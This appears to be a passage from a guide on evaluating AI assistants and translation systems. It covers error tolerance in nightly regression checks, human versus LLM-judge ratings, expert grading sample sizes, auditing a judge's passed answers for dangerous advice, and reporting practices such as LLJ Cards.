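A nightly check for changes that make the assistant worse can tolerate bias that stays the same from night to night, but not much random error. Suppose a judge marks answers to the same 2,000 questions every night, and 6% of its verdicts change even when nobody has altered the assistant. The change in the pass rate then has a standard error of 0.55 points, compared with about 6 points for 100 new human ratings a night. Automatic scores and the refund script are therefore the right choice here, without human ratings. The engineers should also set a high bar for raising an alarm. If they investigate every drop that is significant at the 5% level, they will have about 18 false alarms a year, compared with about one every two years if they wait for a drop of three standard errors, or 1.6 points.

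When engineers choose between two close releases, a bias of one or two points towards either version can decide the result. They can tolerate some random error if they report it and treat an unclear result as a tie. Human votes, corrected with an LLM judge if a pilot study supports it, suit this decision best. The engineers should fix the number of votes in advance, because stopping as soon as one version is significantly ahead would produce too many false positives.

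Showing raters competing outputs together can reduce the time each rating takes. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in ten Japanese translations of the same English documents, seeing one to four at a time. With three on the screen, each passage took 53.7 seconds instead of 77.8, and two translators' scores for the same passage differed by an average of 17.0 points out of 100 instead of 20.0. Part of the time saved may reflect less thorough work, because the translators also marked fewer errors per passage (1.5 instead of 1.9). Showing four translations brought no further gain.

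For open-ended expert work, such as business advice or research proposals, people who can recognise a good answer are the scarcest resource. Evaluators can accept wide error bars here, but not raters who all overlook the same flaw. A few experts are therefore more useful than many crowd workers, and because each problem takes so long to write, it should be graded by two or more of them. Such a study will miss small differences between systems. With 40 problems and one verdict on each, it has an 80% chance of detecting a lead only if the better system wins about 72% of the time. An automated judge may help, but its success on one kind of expert work is weak evidence that it will work on another. The judge in EuroExec ranked the models as the experts did, while most of the judges in *TASTE* did no better than guessing.

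In high-stakes advice, such as medical or legal help, rare serious errors matter more than average quality. Evaluators can tolerate false alarms, which only take up an expert's time, but not missed harm. If experts check 300 randomly chosen answers and find nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe answers.

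A judge can direct experts to suspicious answers, but the experts also need to check some of the answers the judge passes. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 20,000 answers, and experts find 40 dangerous ones among them. They also check 500 of the other 19,000 at random and find one. That rate suggests about 38 dangerous answers among those the judge passed, so it may have caught only half of the total. Because this estimate rests on a single case, the real number could be from 1 to about 210. Even a thorough review of answers doesn't show what people will do with the advice, as the study by Bean and colleagues found, so a trial with users should come before release.

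### Rechecking and reporting

Which checks to repeat depends on what has changed. If the engineers replace the judge, they can test the new one on answers that people have already rated. If they replace the assistant, they need ratings of the new assistant's answers, because the old assistant's answers can't contain a new kind of mistake. If the shop starts serving different customers, it needs questions and raters that represent those customers.

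WMT's organisers carry out a check like this every year. For WMT26, they planned to have people rate every translation system except obviously broken ones, and not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. WMT's yearly tests of metrics can also help evaluators choose one. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that large language models did well at comparing whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference were better on single passages.

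Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, reviewed 82 papers on translation models from 2025 conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. They partly blame awkward software. In a small test of their own tool, five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to set up a simple rating task, compared with 19 to 25 minutes using four other tools.

Readers can judge an evaluation only if they know how the evaluators made these choices. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer 45 questions for people who use LLM judges, drawn from a review of earlier research. The questions are on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Some ask for basic facts, such as the judge's version, the date of use and the full prompt. Others ask for information that papers could easily leave out:

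- What do the criteria miss, and whose values do they reflect?
- Which other models and prompts did the evaluators try, and what were the results?
- Did they change the criteria after seeing how the judge performed?
- What harm could a wrong result cause?
- If the evaluation will continue, how will they maintain it or retire it?

If engineers try 20 grading prompts and report only the one that agrees best with their raters, the reported agreement rate will probably be higher than the prompt would achieve on new answers. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of rated answers and reporting its agreement on another.
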